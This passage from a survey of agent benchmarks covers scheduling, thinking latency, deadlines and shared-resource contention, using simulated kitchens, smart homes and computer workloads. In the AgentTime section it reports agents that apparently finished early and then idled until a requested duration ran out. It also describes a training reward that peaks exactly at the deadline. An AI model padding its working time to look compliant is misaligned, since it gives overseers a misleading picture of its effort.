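This can make starting the slow job first a mistake. Suppose the lettuce in the burger example needs 5 cuts and a cooked patty can sit for only 1 step before assembly. If the cook starts the patty immediately, it is ready after step 4, but the lettuce is not ready until after step 6, so the patty sits for 2 steps and spoils. If the cook makes one cut first, the patty is ready after step 5 and the burger succeeds. Both plans take 8 steps. An agent that has learned only to start slow jobs as early as possible would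 do well in Robotouille but fail here.

ORS3D-60K, a dataset from *Cook and Clean Together* (2025), has about 60,000 household tasks set in 3D scenes of real rooms. A typical task combines several subtasks, such as running the microwave and cleaning the sink. The model has to schedule them efficiently and also identify the right objects in the scene, so a single score would mix scheduling with vision. ParaCook, another cooking benchmark, divides the jobs among several cooks.

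### Exact solvers

Constraint solvers, which predate language models, take a list of jobs, durations and restrictions and search for the schedule that finishes soonest. For problems of modest size, they can also prove that no shorter schedule exists. An agent system that can run code could describe its tasks to a solver and follow the resulting schedule, but the test would then no longer measure the model's own ability to schedule.

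To measure the difference this makes, Zhang and colleagues generated 600 problems like those in AsyncHow, with 5 to 100 steps each, and gave them to four relatively small or fast models. In one condition the model wrote the schedule itself. In another it translated the problem into a specification for CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver. To be correct, an answer had to respect all the constraints and achieve the minimum makespan.

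Without the solver, the four models were right 96% of the time with 5 steps but only 5% of the time with 100 steps. The strongest, Qwen3.6-35B, was right 20% of the time with 100 steps. With the solver, the models were still right 83% of the time at that length. Scheduling mistakes explain only part of the decline, because 77% of the 100-step answers without the solver were missing or malformed. The models may have failed to write out such a long schedule.

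In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the CP-SAT solver the correct steps, durations and dependencies, and it found the right answer every time. Any remaining errors must therefore come from translating the text into those inputs. One model made this kind of error in a run without the solver, when it read "90 days" of writing practice as 90 hours. With a solver attached, such a benchmark measures how accurately a model extracts numbers and dependencies from text.

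Performance also depends on the specification language. The same models averaged 5% when they wrote in PDDL2.1, a formal planning language, for a different solver. PDDL2.1 expresses a dependency indirectly, through facts that one action adds and another requires, and the models often left out one of these facts. In CP-SAT's format, a dependency is a single entry. Researchers who tried only PDDL2.1 might have concluded that solvers do not help.

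On Robotouille itself, the models solved none of the 10 tasks with or without the CP-SAT solver, although in both cases they had to produce the whole plan in advance. Many plans failed at the first or second step because the schedule had the robot use a table without first moving there. Others stacked a chicken that was still raw. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to repeat the "cook" action three times, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe cooking as a single action followed by a delay. In either case, the plan did not keep track of whether the chicken was cooked.

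Zhang and colleagues then made Robo Challenge, a simplified cooking benchmark without the walking and carrying. The models alone produced valid optimal schedules for 39.8% of its tasks, and the models with CP-SAT did so for 98.8%. The two benchmarks evidently test different abilities. Robotouille mostly tests whether an agent can keep track of a detailed physical state, and a good schedule helps little if the agent can't. Song and Hoehndorf's system, which reruns its planner with updated facts after every action, reached 41.3% on Robotouille's asynchronous tasks. This suggests planning software is more useful there when it receives regular feedback.

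Whether to allow a solver depends on what the score is for. A company that wants an agent to run a kitchen should test it with all its usual tools, including any solver. A researcher who wants to know whether a language model can schedule should disable code execution, or at least report results with and without it separately. In both cases the solver's result is a useful baseline, because it shows how much time a perfect schedule would save. If the optimal schedule is barely shorter than doing the jobs one after another, the benchmark cannot distinguish good schedulers from bad ones.

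### Fixed durations and free thinking

In most of these benchmarks, every duration is fixed in advance, and the instructions often state it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude random effects. Durations in real work vary widely, as they did for the hospital tasks in the previous section. If a patty always takes 3 steps, a cook can plan the whole burger without looking at the stove again. If it takes anywhere from 2 to 6, the cook has to decide how often to check, and each check interrupts the cutting. A solver can't work out the best plan from a single list of durations, because the best action depends on what the cook finds at each check.

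Jobs can also fail or report their results twice, which cooking benchmarks generally leave out. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests this with software agents. A main agent hands out subtasks to other agents, whose results arrive at different times. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1 out of 100. The average score across all models was 60.7 when some subtasks lagged behind the rest, but 12.2 when a subagent failed and 8.6 when a result arrived more than once. Some main agents also stopped before the result they needed had arrived. The categories use different underlying tasks, so the comparison is rough, but late results seem to have been easier to handle than failures or repeated results. An agent that does well with Robotouille's reliable timers may therefore do badly when a background job fails.

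Robotouille also omits thinking time, as its clock stops while the agent decides what to do. Liu and colleagues report that, on the tasks both their harness and ReCAP solved, ReCAP called the model about 53 times per asynchronous task and 32 times per synchronous one. Li, Yan and Mortazavi note that a typical reasoning trace of around 1,000 tokens takes several seconds to generate, even on dedicated hardware. At that speed, 53 calls would take several minutes, and a real patty would keep cooking in the meantime.

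## Thinking time and deadlines

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it outputs an action. The time this takes is the agent's latency. The effect of latency depends on whether the simulated clock advances with each action (as in Robotouille), with each token, or continuously.

A per-token clock advances the world one step each time the model generates a certain number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action. A continuous clock keeps running while the model computes.

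| Clock | What a deadline limits | What the clock ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | Number of actions | All thinking time |
| Per token | Amount of thinking | Speed of the hardware, delays from tools and networks |
| Continuous | Everything that takes time | Nothing, but results vary with hardware and server load |

Suppose a pot of soup boils over after 12 steps on a per-action clock. An agent that generates 50 tokens before each action and one that generates 50,000 both get 12 actions, so the deadline tests only whether the plan is short enough. Under the other two clocks, the agent that generates more tokens gets fewer actions before the soup boils over, possibly none.

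For example, a model that generates 4,000 tokens before each decision, at 20 milliseconds per token, takes 4,000 × 0.02 = 80 seconds per decision. If a pan must come off the heat within 3 minutes, the agent can make two decisions, which take 160 seconds and leave 20 seconds for the actions. A third decision would arrive after 240 seconds, a minute late. At 47 milliseconds per token, the first decision would take 188 seconds and miss the deadline. A per-token clock would not distinguish between these two speeds.

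### Games that do not wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games with a clock that counts tokens. At each timeout, the game applies the action the model has chosen. If the model hasn't chosen one, the game applies a default action, which is to keep moving in the same direction or, in one game, to stand still.

The researchers set the timeout in tokens and convert tokens to time with the formula *T* = *N* × (time per output token), where *N* is the number of tokens generated. The formula leaves out the time the model takes to read its prompt, which is negligible when the answer is long. Because the timeout is a token count, the test gives comparable results on fast and slow hardware.

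Each game has a different reason to act in time:

- In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of moving cars, and a collision sends it back to the start.
- In Snake, the player eats apples that disappear after a while. The snake grows with each apple and can trap itself.
- In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a scripted partner, who takes onions to a pot or a counter at random.

The researchers compared three agent designs built from two DeepSeek models that are now old. The reactive agent uses V3, which answers without extended reasoning, and chooses one move per step. The planning agent uses R1, which reasons for as long as it needs and then produces a series of moves. The third, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. R1 reasons continuously, and towards the end of each step V3 reads the latest state and R1's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

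Scores run from 0 to 1. At medium difficulty, the averages over the three games were as follows:

| Tokens per step | Planning agent | Reactive agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because its information was out of date. In one game of Snake, it planned a route from the snake's old position while the snake kept moving, then followed the route into a wall.

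The reactive agent always answered within 4,000 tokens, so time pressure did not affect it, but difficulty did. With 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy levels to 0.15 on the hard ones, which had longer crossings, more obstacles and a longer kitchen counter, while AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In Snake, the reactive agent would go for the nearest apple even when this trapped it a few moves later.

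In Snake, the planning agent outscored AgileThinker at the slowest speed (0.96 against 0.83), and the reactive agent outscored it at the fastest (0.48 against 0.42).

To test whether AgileThinker did well only because two models generate more tokens per step than one, the researchers made the models take turns, so that together they generated no more than a single model would. AgileThinker then scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, compared with 0.84, 0.54 and 0.92 when the models ran in parallel. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining the two kinds of reasoning. When the researchers instead cut R1 off at a token limit, it scored about 0.01, because its reasoning usually ended without a usable move.

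The researchers also tested the conversion from tokens to seconds, using DeepSeek's public service. Running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens (*R*² = 0.9986), at 0.047 seconds per token. They then ran the games on a real clock, with a step every 6 minutes, enough time for roughly 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games and beat both other agents in each.

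This supports the conversion for one provider and for games without slow tools, but a car moves only once every six minutes, far less often than in real traffic. With one step per second, the same service would generate only about 21 tokens per step. The researchers also warn that comparisons between different models in the Gym may be unfair, since models divide text into tokens differently. The Gym is better suited to comparing agent designs that use the same models.

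### The effect of latency alone

The clearest measurement of how much latency hurts performance comes from a simulated phone. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that involve email, messages, a calendar and a taxi app. Their software platform, Agents Research Environments (ARE), has a continuous clock, so a message can arrive while the model is still generating its answer. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation skips ahead to the next event, so a long wait takes little real time to test.

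One category of 160 tasks, called Time, requires actions at particular moments. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after 3 minutes. The scoring software accepts an action from 5 seconds before the due time to 25 seconds after it. An agent that wakes up at exactly 3 minutes and generates a token every 20 milliseconds therefore has 25 seconds, or 1,250 tokens, to place the order.

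Froger and colleagues ran these tasks in two modes. In the default mode, generation used up simulated time, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting completed 0.0% of the tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1%. In the "instant" mode, generation took no simulated time, and GPT-5 completed 34.4%, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 26.7%. The tasks and harness were the same in both modes, so the differences in scores, and the change in which model did better, come from latency.

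Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its success rate from 31.9% to 69.2% on tasks that require a long series of actions but have no time limit, and lowered it from 5.2% to 0.0% on the Time tasks, which do have time limits. A developer who tested only with a frozen clock would choose the high setting for both kinds of task.

Even in the instant mode, GPT-5 failed about two-thirds of the Time tasks. The harness may have caused some of these failures, because it makes one tool call at a time and some tasks need several actions within a narrow window. Both models date from 2025, so their success rates are not evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

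### Scheduling household devices

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated home in which agents without bodies control devices by sending commands. Its clock advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step the simulator updates the temperature, humidity, light and air quality in every room, so an air conditioner set to 25°C cools the room gradually. The clock normally runs in real time, but it can jump forward to when a scheduled command is due.

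A typical scheduling request is to turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes. The agent has to look up how long the dishwasher has left, work out the finishing time and register a command for that time. The simulator then jumps ahead and checks the lights. Other requests require two machines to finish together. If the washing machine has 50 minutes left and the dishwasher needs 35, the agent should start the dishwasher in 15 minutes. The simulator accepts a schedule without checking that it will work and does not notify the agent if a command later fails.

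Seo and colleagues tested 18 agents and found scheduling the hardest category. GPT-5.1 did substantially better on it than the others but took three to five times as long to respond, which they considered impractical for a smart home. The success rate does not reflect this delay. An agent asked to turn off the lights in ten minutes has plenty of time to think, so these tasks mostly test whether it can calculate with times and use a scheduler, and hardly test its speed.

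In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of SimuHome with newer models. Fifteen of their tasks had time requirements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in the Claude Code harness, met all the requirements on 10 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Codex harness, each did so on 8. With only 15 tasks, this difference is too small to rank the systems.

The same three systems had overall SimuHome scores of 92% to 95%, so a high average can hide frequent timing failures. Often the agent had scheduled a command, but the device was not in the required state when the evaluator checked, or the room had not reached the target temperature or humidity by the deadline. With another harness, Hermes, agents sometimes did not schedule the command.

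### Scoring a deadline

The simplest rule gives a task full credit if it finishes by its deadline and none if it finishes later. Gaia2's window also rejects actions that are more than 5 seconds early, which makes sense for a reminder but not for an urgent delivery. SimuHome checks a device's state at the target time, so the exact moment of the action matters less. If the lights must be off at 8:00, turning them off at 7:55 may be good enough.

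All these rules treat a task that is a few minutes late the same as one that is an hour late. In a hospital or a restaurant, a longer delay usually does more harm. The Gym's Freeway game penalizes delay more gradually, with an unscaled score of 100 minus the number of steps taken to cross.

A deadline rule can also encourage agents to use all the time available. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained models with a reward that is zero if the time used, *t*, exceeds the limit *T*ₘₐₓ. A correct answer within the limit earns a fixed reward plus a bonus proportional to

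sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*ₘₐₓ).

The bonus is largest when *t* equals *T*ₘₐₓ, so a correct answer scores highest exactly at the deadline, and an answer that is even slightly late earns nothing. This may suit a mathematics exam, where extra thinking can improve the answer, but it would be a poor rule for a cook, who could use the spare minutes for the next dish and needs some margin in case the oven is slow.

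### Thinking during an action

A robot does not have to stand still while the model thinks, since the model can plan the next action while the robot carries out the current one. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, calculate the total time for steps 0 to *N* as

*T* = think₀ + Σ max(thinkᵢ, actᵢ₋₁) + act_N,

where the sum runs from step 1 to step *N*. Suppose a robot performs three actions of 4 seconds each, and the model thinks for 3 seconds before each one. If the robot waits for the model every time, the job takes 21 seconds. With overlap, it takes 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15. If the model needs 10 seconds per decision, overlap only reduces the total from 42 seconds to 34, because the robot still spends most of its time waiting.

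PACE therefore also limits how much the model thinks. For a 4-second action and a model that generates 150 tokens per second, it allows about 540 tokens, after small deductions for delays and writing out the action. It allows more tokens after a failed action and fewer after a successful one.

Huang and colleagues tested PACE with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on Robotouille's 100 synchronous instances. With unlimited thinking, the model averaged 1,335 seconds of thinking and 116 seconds of action per attempt. PACE cut the thinking to 193 seconds, about two-thirds of which overlapped with action. The success rate rose from 6% to 10%, but chance could easily explain this difference (*p* = 0.18). The experiment therefore shows that PACE greatly reduces thinking time, but not that it improves planning.

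The saving is probably also overstated. Robotouille's clock stops during thinking, so the researchers calculated the times by assuming, for example, 3 seconds for a movement and 5 for cutting or cooking. In their published algorithm, the model also sees the result of each action before it starts the thinking that supposedly overlaps with that action. With a real robot, the model would have to start thinking before it knew whether the robot had picked up the lettuce, so it would have to plan for the robot dropping it.

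### Estimating one's own running time

An agent deciding whether it has time for another round of thinking before a deadline needs to know roughly how long the round will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests this kind of judgement on 222 tasks, including coding, research and the use of office software. A cook with several dishes to finish has to make the same kind of estimate, though none of the tasks is set in a kitchen.

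In one experiment, agents forecast how long each task would take and then did it in a separate run without a time limit. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra, 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Astra's factor also applied to a single 80-second decision, a typical forecast would be either 28 seconds or 232. A low forecast might lead the agent to start thinking with too little time left, and a high one might lead it to give up when it had enough. Most of the forecasts were too high, which is the safer error when a deadline is strict.

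The agents were better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, as long as their records contained clues such as timestamps. Sol's typical error was a factor of only 1.07 with these clues, but it rose to 5.38 when the researchers removed them. The agents apparently worked out the time from their logs and had little other way to judge it. A harness that prints the time with every observation may therefore improve an agent's score considerably, so researchers should report whether their harness prints it.

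Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Working for a set period is not quite the same as meeting a deadline. Another 34% of Astra's runs ended more than 5% late and would have missed a strict deadline, although Astra might have stopped earlier if given one.

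An agent that uses the full time may not work for all of it. The researchers read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than plain questions. In 14 of them, the agent had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up.

### Training with a running clock

Most of the agents above learned to reason in environments that pause while they think. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, from November 2026, describes a way to train a model in an environment that keeps running while it reasons. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and two games, Snake and Frogger (in which a frog crosses a road). They tested the model with 50 to 400 tokens per step, far fewer than in Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

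The training differed from conventional training in three ways. The game kept running while the model reasoned, each new game state appeared in the middle of that reasoning, and the game started slowly and gradually sped up. In Snake, at 50 tokens per step, a conventionally trained model earned 0.02 of the available reward. Keeping the game running during reasoning raised this to 0.55, adding the new states raised it to 0.60, and gradually speeding up the game raised it to 0.85.

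The researchers also separated two kinds of failure. A real-time error is a failure by inaction, for instance when a car hits the frog while the model is still thinking. A logic error is a wrong move, such as jumping in front of a car. On a Frogger task that the models had not trained on, with 50 tokens per step, the results were:

| Training | Real-time errors | Logic errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
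| Clock stopped during thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Running clock, with all three changes | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The first model failed because it acted too late, while the second acted on time but chose badly. A single success rate would not show this difference, but any benchmark with deadlines could report the two kinds of error separately.

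AgileThinker looks less promising in the same experiments. When built from the conventionally trained small model, it earned an average of only 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks. Its good results in the Gym may have depended on larger models and longer steps. The evidence for the new training method is also limited to one small model in two simple games. The training would have to take place in simulation, because a real kitchen can't be gradually sped up.

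### Latency and hardware

One objection to scoring agents on a continuous clock is that latency depends on the hardware and the provider's servers, so it is not a property of the model. In the pan example, a change from 47 to 20 milliseconds per token allowed two decisions instead of none, although the model and its reasoning stayed the same. Busy servers and failed requests have similar effects. Differences in server speed therefore reduce the construct validity of a score meant to measure reasoning. Froger and colleagues tried to keep outages and rate limits out of their results by pausing the simulation during each response and then advancing the clock by a simulated generation time.

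A delay in a deployed agent can burn the food whatever its cause, so a restaurant that wants to use an agent should test it on the servers it will actually use. Hardware is also only part of the cause. The planning agent's score still fell from 0.92 to 0.05 under the Gym's per-token clock, which ignores hardware speed. The number of tokens a model generates before it acts, and whether it generates fewer when time is short, depend on its training and settings.

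Which model does best can also depend on how quickly the environment responds. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of several sizes the same hardware and a fixed time to play text games. When the games responded instantly, the model with 8 billion parameters beat those with 14 and 32 billion in one game, Detective, at time limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models had a similar number of turns, and the largest did best in all four games. A per-token clock would not capture this effect, because it does not count time spent waiting for an action to finish.

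Researchers can make their results useful on different hardware by reporting both the number of tokens and the time per token. They can also test at several speeds. During training, Ma and colleagues multiplied generation time by a factor to imitate faster and slower machines, and a benchmark could publish a score for each factor. In Gaia2's instant mode, the extreme case, generation takes no time. Results in this mode suggest that faster servers alone would not have raised GPT-5's success rate on the Time tasks much above 34.4%.

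## Competition for shared resources

Contention occurs when jobs or agents need the same limited resource at the same time. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with one stove, so only one can fry at a time. Cook A fries a piece of fish for 3 minutes, then spends 8 minutes boning and plating it. Cook B fries a patty for 10 minutes, then spends 1 minute assembling a burger.

| Kitchen | Fish on stove | Fish served | Patty on stove | Burger served | Makespan |
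|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stoves | 0–3 | 11 | 0–10 | 11 | 11 minutes |
| One stove, fish first | 0–3 | 11 | 3–13 | 14 | 14 minutes |
| One stove, patty first | 10–13 | 21 | 0–10 | 11 | 21 minutes |

The two dishes need the stove for a total of 13 minutes, and whichever comes off last needs at least 1 more minute of work, so any one-stove schedule takes at least 14 minutes. The missing stove therefore adds 3 minutes. Frying the patty first adds another 7, which the cooks could have avoided. A fair test compares an agent system with the best schedule for the equipment it has, because otherwise all 10 minutes would count against the agent.

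Simulators usually represent contention by marking equipment as busy. In CuisineWorld, the text-based kitchen in *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang et al., 2023), a running blender is marked "occupy", and no cook can use it until it stops.

### ParaCook

*ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can direct one to three cooks to complete an order of one to four dishes as quickly as possible. The kitchen is a grid, and walking takes 1 unit of time per square. Cutting takes 4 units, cooking in a pot 16, frying in a pan 24 and washing a plate 6. Picking something up takes no time. Food in pots and pans cooks unattended, but cutting and washing keep a cook busy.

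Each kitchen has two stations of each type, and only one cook at a time can use a cutting board or a sink. Plates can run out too, since a dirty plate comes back 10 units after a dish is served and then needs washing. Cooks can walk through each other, so they never compete for floor space.

Shared stations limit how much extra cooks can help. Four plain burgers need 4 × 24 = 96 units of frying. If two patties can fry at once, the order takes at least 48 units, however many cooks there are.

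One model plans for all the cooks, and in the main experiments it writes the whole plan before any cook moves. A run succeeds if every dish is correct. For successful runs, the benchmark also reports the completion time as a percentage of an upper bound. This bound is the time the run would take if all the steps happened one after another and every walk crossed the entire kitchen, so even a mediocre plan scores far below 100%.

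GPT-5 succeeded on 65% of the 360 tasks and 45% of the hard ones. The other four models, also from 2025, averaged between 2% and 47%. People completed every order in a smaller set of tasks, while GPT-5 completed 50% of the hard orders in that set, or 40% when it had to reason step by step. People were also faster on hard orders, taking 15.3% of the upper bound, compared with 17.6% to 19.0% for GPT-5's successful runs.

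These results are weaker evidence about contention than the design suggests. GPT-5's successful runs on hard tasks lasted 88 units on average, including 74 of walking and 4 of waiting. People's runs lasted 74 units, including 61 of walking and 6 of waiting. Walking accounted for nearly all of the difference. Some of the extra walking may have been detours to a free station, but the cooks spent little time queuing. ParaCook's measure of how busy the cooks are is also misleading, because it apparently counts walking as work. GPT-5's cooks counted as busy 94% to 96% of the time on hard orders, compared with 91% for people's cooks, but still finished later.

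The failures had little to do with contention either. The models commonly tried to send a cook to a square that a workstation already occupied, use a station from too far away, or pick something up with full hands. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also made an abstract version with jobs, durations and dependencies but no map. In that version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a valid schedule every time, and their schedules were about 2% longer than the optimum that a constraint solver found. The full kitchen has no comparable optimum because walking times depend on where everybody is. As in Robotouille, the models could schedule well but often lost track of the physical state.

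Adding cooks gave the clearest sign of contention. A second cook shortened successful runs considerably, but a third hardly shortened them further. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the shared stations, since a third cook cannot chop when both boards are in use. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of stations, for example by adding a third cutting board.

Newer models probably do better at this kind of planning. *CoCoBench* (2026), another test in which several simulated bodies have to cooperate, reports 84.8% success for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its tasks are different, so the two scores are not comparable.

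### Orders that keep arriving

In ParaCook, the model knows every order before it starts. In a restaurant, orders keep arriving while the cooks are busy with earlier ones.

CuisineWorld was an early exception to the fixed list. It adds a new order at regular intervals and removes any order that the cooks have not finished within its lifetime. Gong and colleagues run each level at several intervals, five by default, from relaxed to very busy. The score is the average completion rate:

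CoS = (1/*M*) Σ completedᵢ / (completedᵢ + failedᵢ),

where *M* is the number of intervals and *i* runs over them. The separate rates are more useful than the average. An agent that completes every order at a slow pace and none at a fast one could get the same average as one that completes half the orders at any pace, although a restaurant would use the two very differently.

*DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) is the newest kitchen benchmark in which orders arrive over time. One model controls two cooks in 20 rendered kitchens. In eight of these, the cooks must share equipment such as chopping boards and pots. In three others, a barrier separates the cooks, so they must pass food across a counter. An order arrives every 1,000 steps and expires after 3,000. A correct delivery earns 20 points plus a tip that shrinks as the customer waits.

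GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 35% of orders, or 1.4 of the four in an average episode. A scripted program given the location of every station completed 21.3%, so its score is a baseline and not an upper limit. The low completion rates cannot be attributed to contention alone, because the models also had to find the stations in a picture and all ran at a low reasoning setting. The load is also light, since at these intervals at most about three of the four orders can be waiting at once. As in Robotouille, the clock stops while the model generates its response.

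A kitchen benchmark that measures only success can also miss contention if its tasks are too easy. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), two agents share stations that only one of them can use at a time, and they cannot send each other messages. Almost every episode ended with a delivered dish, so the paper reports how many dishes the agents delivered in 50 steps. Agents that keep blocking each other deliver fewer.

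### A stream of tasks on one computer

The best evidence on managing many tasks comes from AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses real computer tasks, such as compiling software and training a text classifier, instead of kitchen tasks. The tasks run on a machine with 4 CPU cores and 8 GiB of memory.

In the individual setting, each task runs alone on the machine. In the stream setting, the same tasks arrive over time and share the machine. The agent system can look up only the tasks released so far. It claims tasks in order of arrival and decides how many to work on at once, and it can hand tasks to subagents to work on several in parallel. A medium workload has 10 tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, with 150 minutes to finish. A heavy one has 20 tasks over an hour, with 240 minutes.

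The table gives the average success rates, with partial credit, and the share of heavy-workload tasks that each system never claimed.

| Agent system | Medium, individual | Medium, stream | Heavy, individual | Heavy, stream | Heavy, never claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 30% |
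| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% | 48% |

All five systems lost 13 to 23 points on heavy workloads. On medium workloads, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored within 0.6 points of each other when each task ran alone, but 68% and 54% when the tasks arrived as a stream.

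Some loss was almost inevitable for a system that did one task at a time. GLM-5.3 took a total of 722 minutes to run the tasks in a heavy workload individually, so it would have had to keep about three going throughout to finish them in 240 minutes. In the stream, tasks also share a file system, and the agent receives extra instructions and tools for managing its queue. The drop therefore measures the whole effect of moving from isolated tasks to a shared workload, not just the effect of scheduling.

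Most of that loss came from tasks that the agent never claimed, did not finish in time, or finished only after exceeding the memory limit. These tasks accounted for 7.3 of the 13 points Claude Opus 5 lost, 16.4 of the 19.3 points Kimi K3 lost, and the entire loss for the other three systems. Agents lost at most 1.3 points on tasks they completed normally.

In 9 of its 15 heavy runs, GLM-5.3 claimed all 20 tasks and scored 51% on average. In the other six it claimed only 5 to 10 and scored 35%. It still issued hundreds of commands in those six runs, but used them on the one or two tasks it already had and rarely requested another. The number of tasks it claimed could vary widely even on the same workload. In three identical attempts at one workload, it claimed 20, 8 and 8 tasks. Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause. Two of the six runs had filled the model's context window, the amount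 of text it can take in at once, so a long history may have contributed.

To see whether better management would help, the researchers ran GLM-5.3 under four policies:

| Policy | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Two tasks at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% |
| Agent decides | 53.9% | 44.4% |
| Agent decides, with written guidance | 60.2% | 39.2% |

When the agent could hold only one task at a time, it left 73% of heavy-workload tasks unclaimed. Extending the time limit to ten hours closed only about a quarter of the gap between this policy and letting the agent decide how many tasks to hold. A fixed limit of two tasks came within four points of the best policy on both kinds of workload, although it requires no judgement about the workload. The written guidance made the agent claim more of the heavy tasks but deliver fewer. The comparison tested only GLM-5.3,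 so a fixed limit of two might not suit Claude Opus 5, which held between 6 and 19 tasks at its busiest.

The processor evidently had spare capacity, since median use stayed below 30% under every policy while tasks waited. Memory was scarcer. One task needed about 5 GiB, so a second of that size would have exceeded the machine's limit. When the researchers released all the heavy tasks at once, GLM-5.3 exceeded the memory limit in 7 of 15 runs instead of 2, and its score fell from 44.4% to 29.9%. The containers did not enforce the limit, but tasks finished after the first overrun earned no credit. A real machine might have stopped the program instead.

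*PeakBench* (2026) also found that agents can put the steps of a job in a sensible order and still start more of them at once than the machine's resources allow. Listing each tool's resource needs helped some models more than others. *ToolSched* (2026) leaves the decision to software, which delays some agents' commands so that they do not all run at once. A benchmark that allows such software, or a constraint solver, may not test the model's own ability to schedule.

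### What a fixed list of orders leaves out

An agent system's success at single dishes does not show how well it would run a busy kitchen. In AOS-Bench, systems with nearly equal scores on individual tasks differed considerably once tasks piled up. Much of the drop in performance came from tasks the systems did not take on, and a kitchen benchmark with a fixed list of orders may not test for this failure. ParaCook, for example, puts every order in the prompt and requires the model to plan them all, so the model never has to interrupt its work to check for new ones.

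GLM-5.3 stopped claiming tasks during runs that lasted hours. A simulated kitchen would probably need long episodes and a steady flow of orders to produce the same failure. Adding a few late orders might not be enough, because a kitchen episode may take a model a few dozen decisions. The benchmark should report how many orders the agent never started, separately from how many it started and spoiled. Repeated runs also matter because Kimi K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three attempts at the same 30-task workload.

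Tasks in AOS-Bench have no deadlines or priorities, and the agent cannot choose which to do next. So the benchmark would not test whether a cook fries the fish before the patty, the decision that added 7 minutes in the one-stove kitchen.

### Teams of agents

In ParaCook and DuoCook, a single model directs all the cooks. Separate agents, each with its own view of the work, also have to agree on who does what. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of this coordination. They gave 20 small programming tasks in a shared set of files to teams of one to five copies of a model.

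Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the most that extra workers can help. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel, *s* workers can speed up the whole job by at most

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* = 0.9, and at most 1.2 times as fast when *p* = 0.2. The formula leaves out the time agents spend waiting for each other or exchanging messages.

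The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so a typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests also rose from 4 to 19 when teams organised themselves. In one run, three agents claimed the same task in the first round and started writing different versions of it. In another, a blocked agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row. The figures for self-organised teams are probably too favourable, because the researchers repeated runs that timed out, and only self-organised teams timed out.

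A lock was meant to prevent some of these conflicts by rejecting edits to a file that another agent held and returning an explanation, but agents still replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round. Similarly, a lock on a cutting board would stop two cooks from chopping on it at once, but would not stop the second from throwing away what the first had chopped. Choosing their own tasks did help in one way, because faster agents could take over work from slower ones. The slowest agent in a round finished 1.4 seconds behind the average in these teams, compared with 2.6 seconds in teams with assigned tasks.

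Teams do better when the work can be split into separate parts and the workers share little equipment. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a planner to divide each job among up to five workers. Each worker had its own computer desktop, mouse and keyboard, so the workers did not compete for equipment. This system completed 46.4% of 233 office and web tasks, 12.9 percentage points more than the best single agent, and its longest chain of steps was about half as long.

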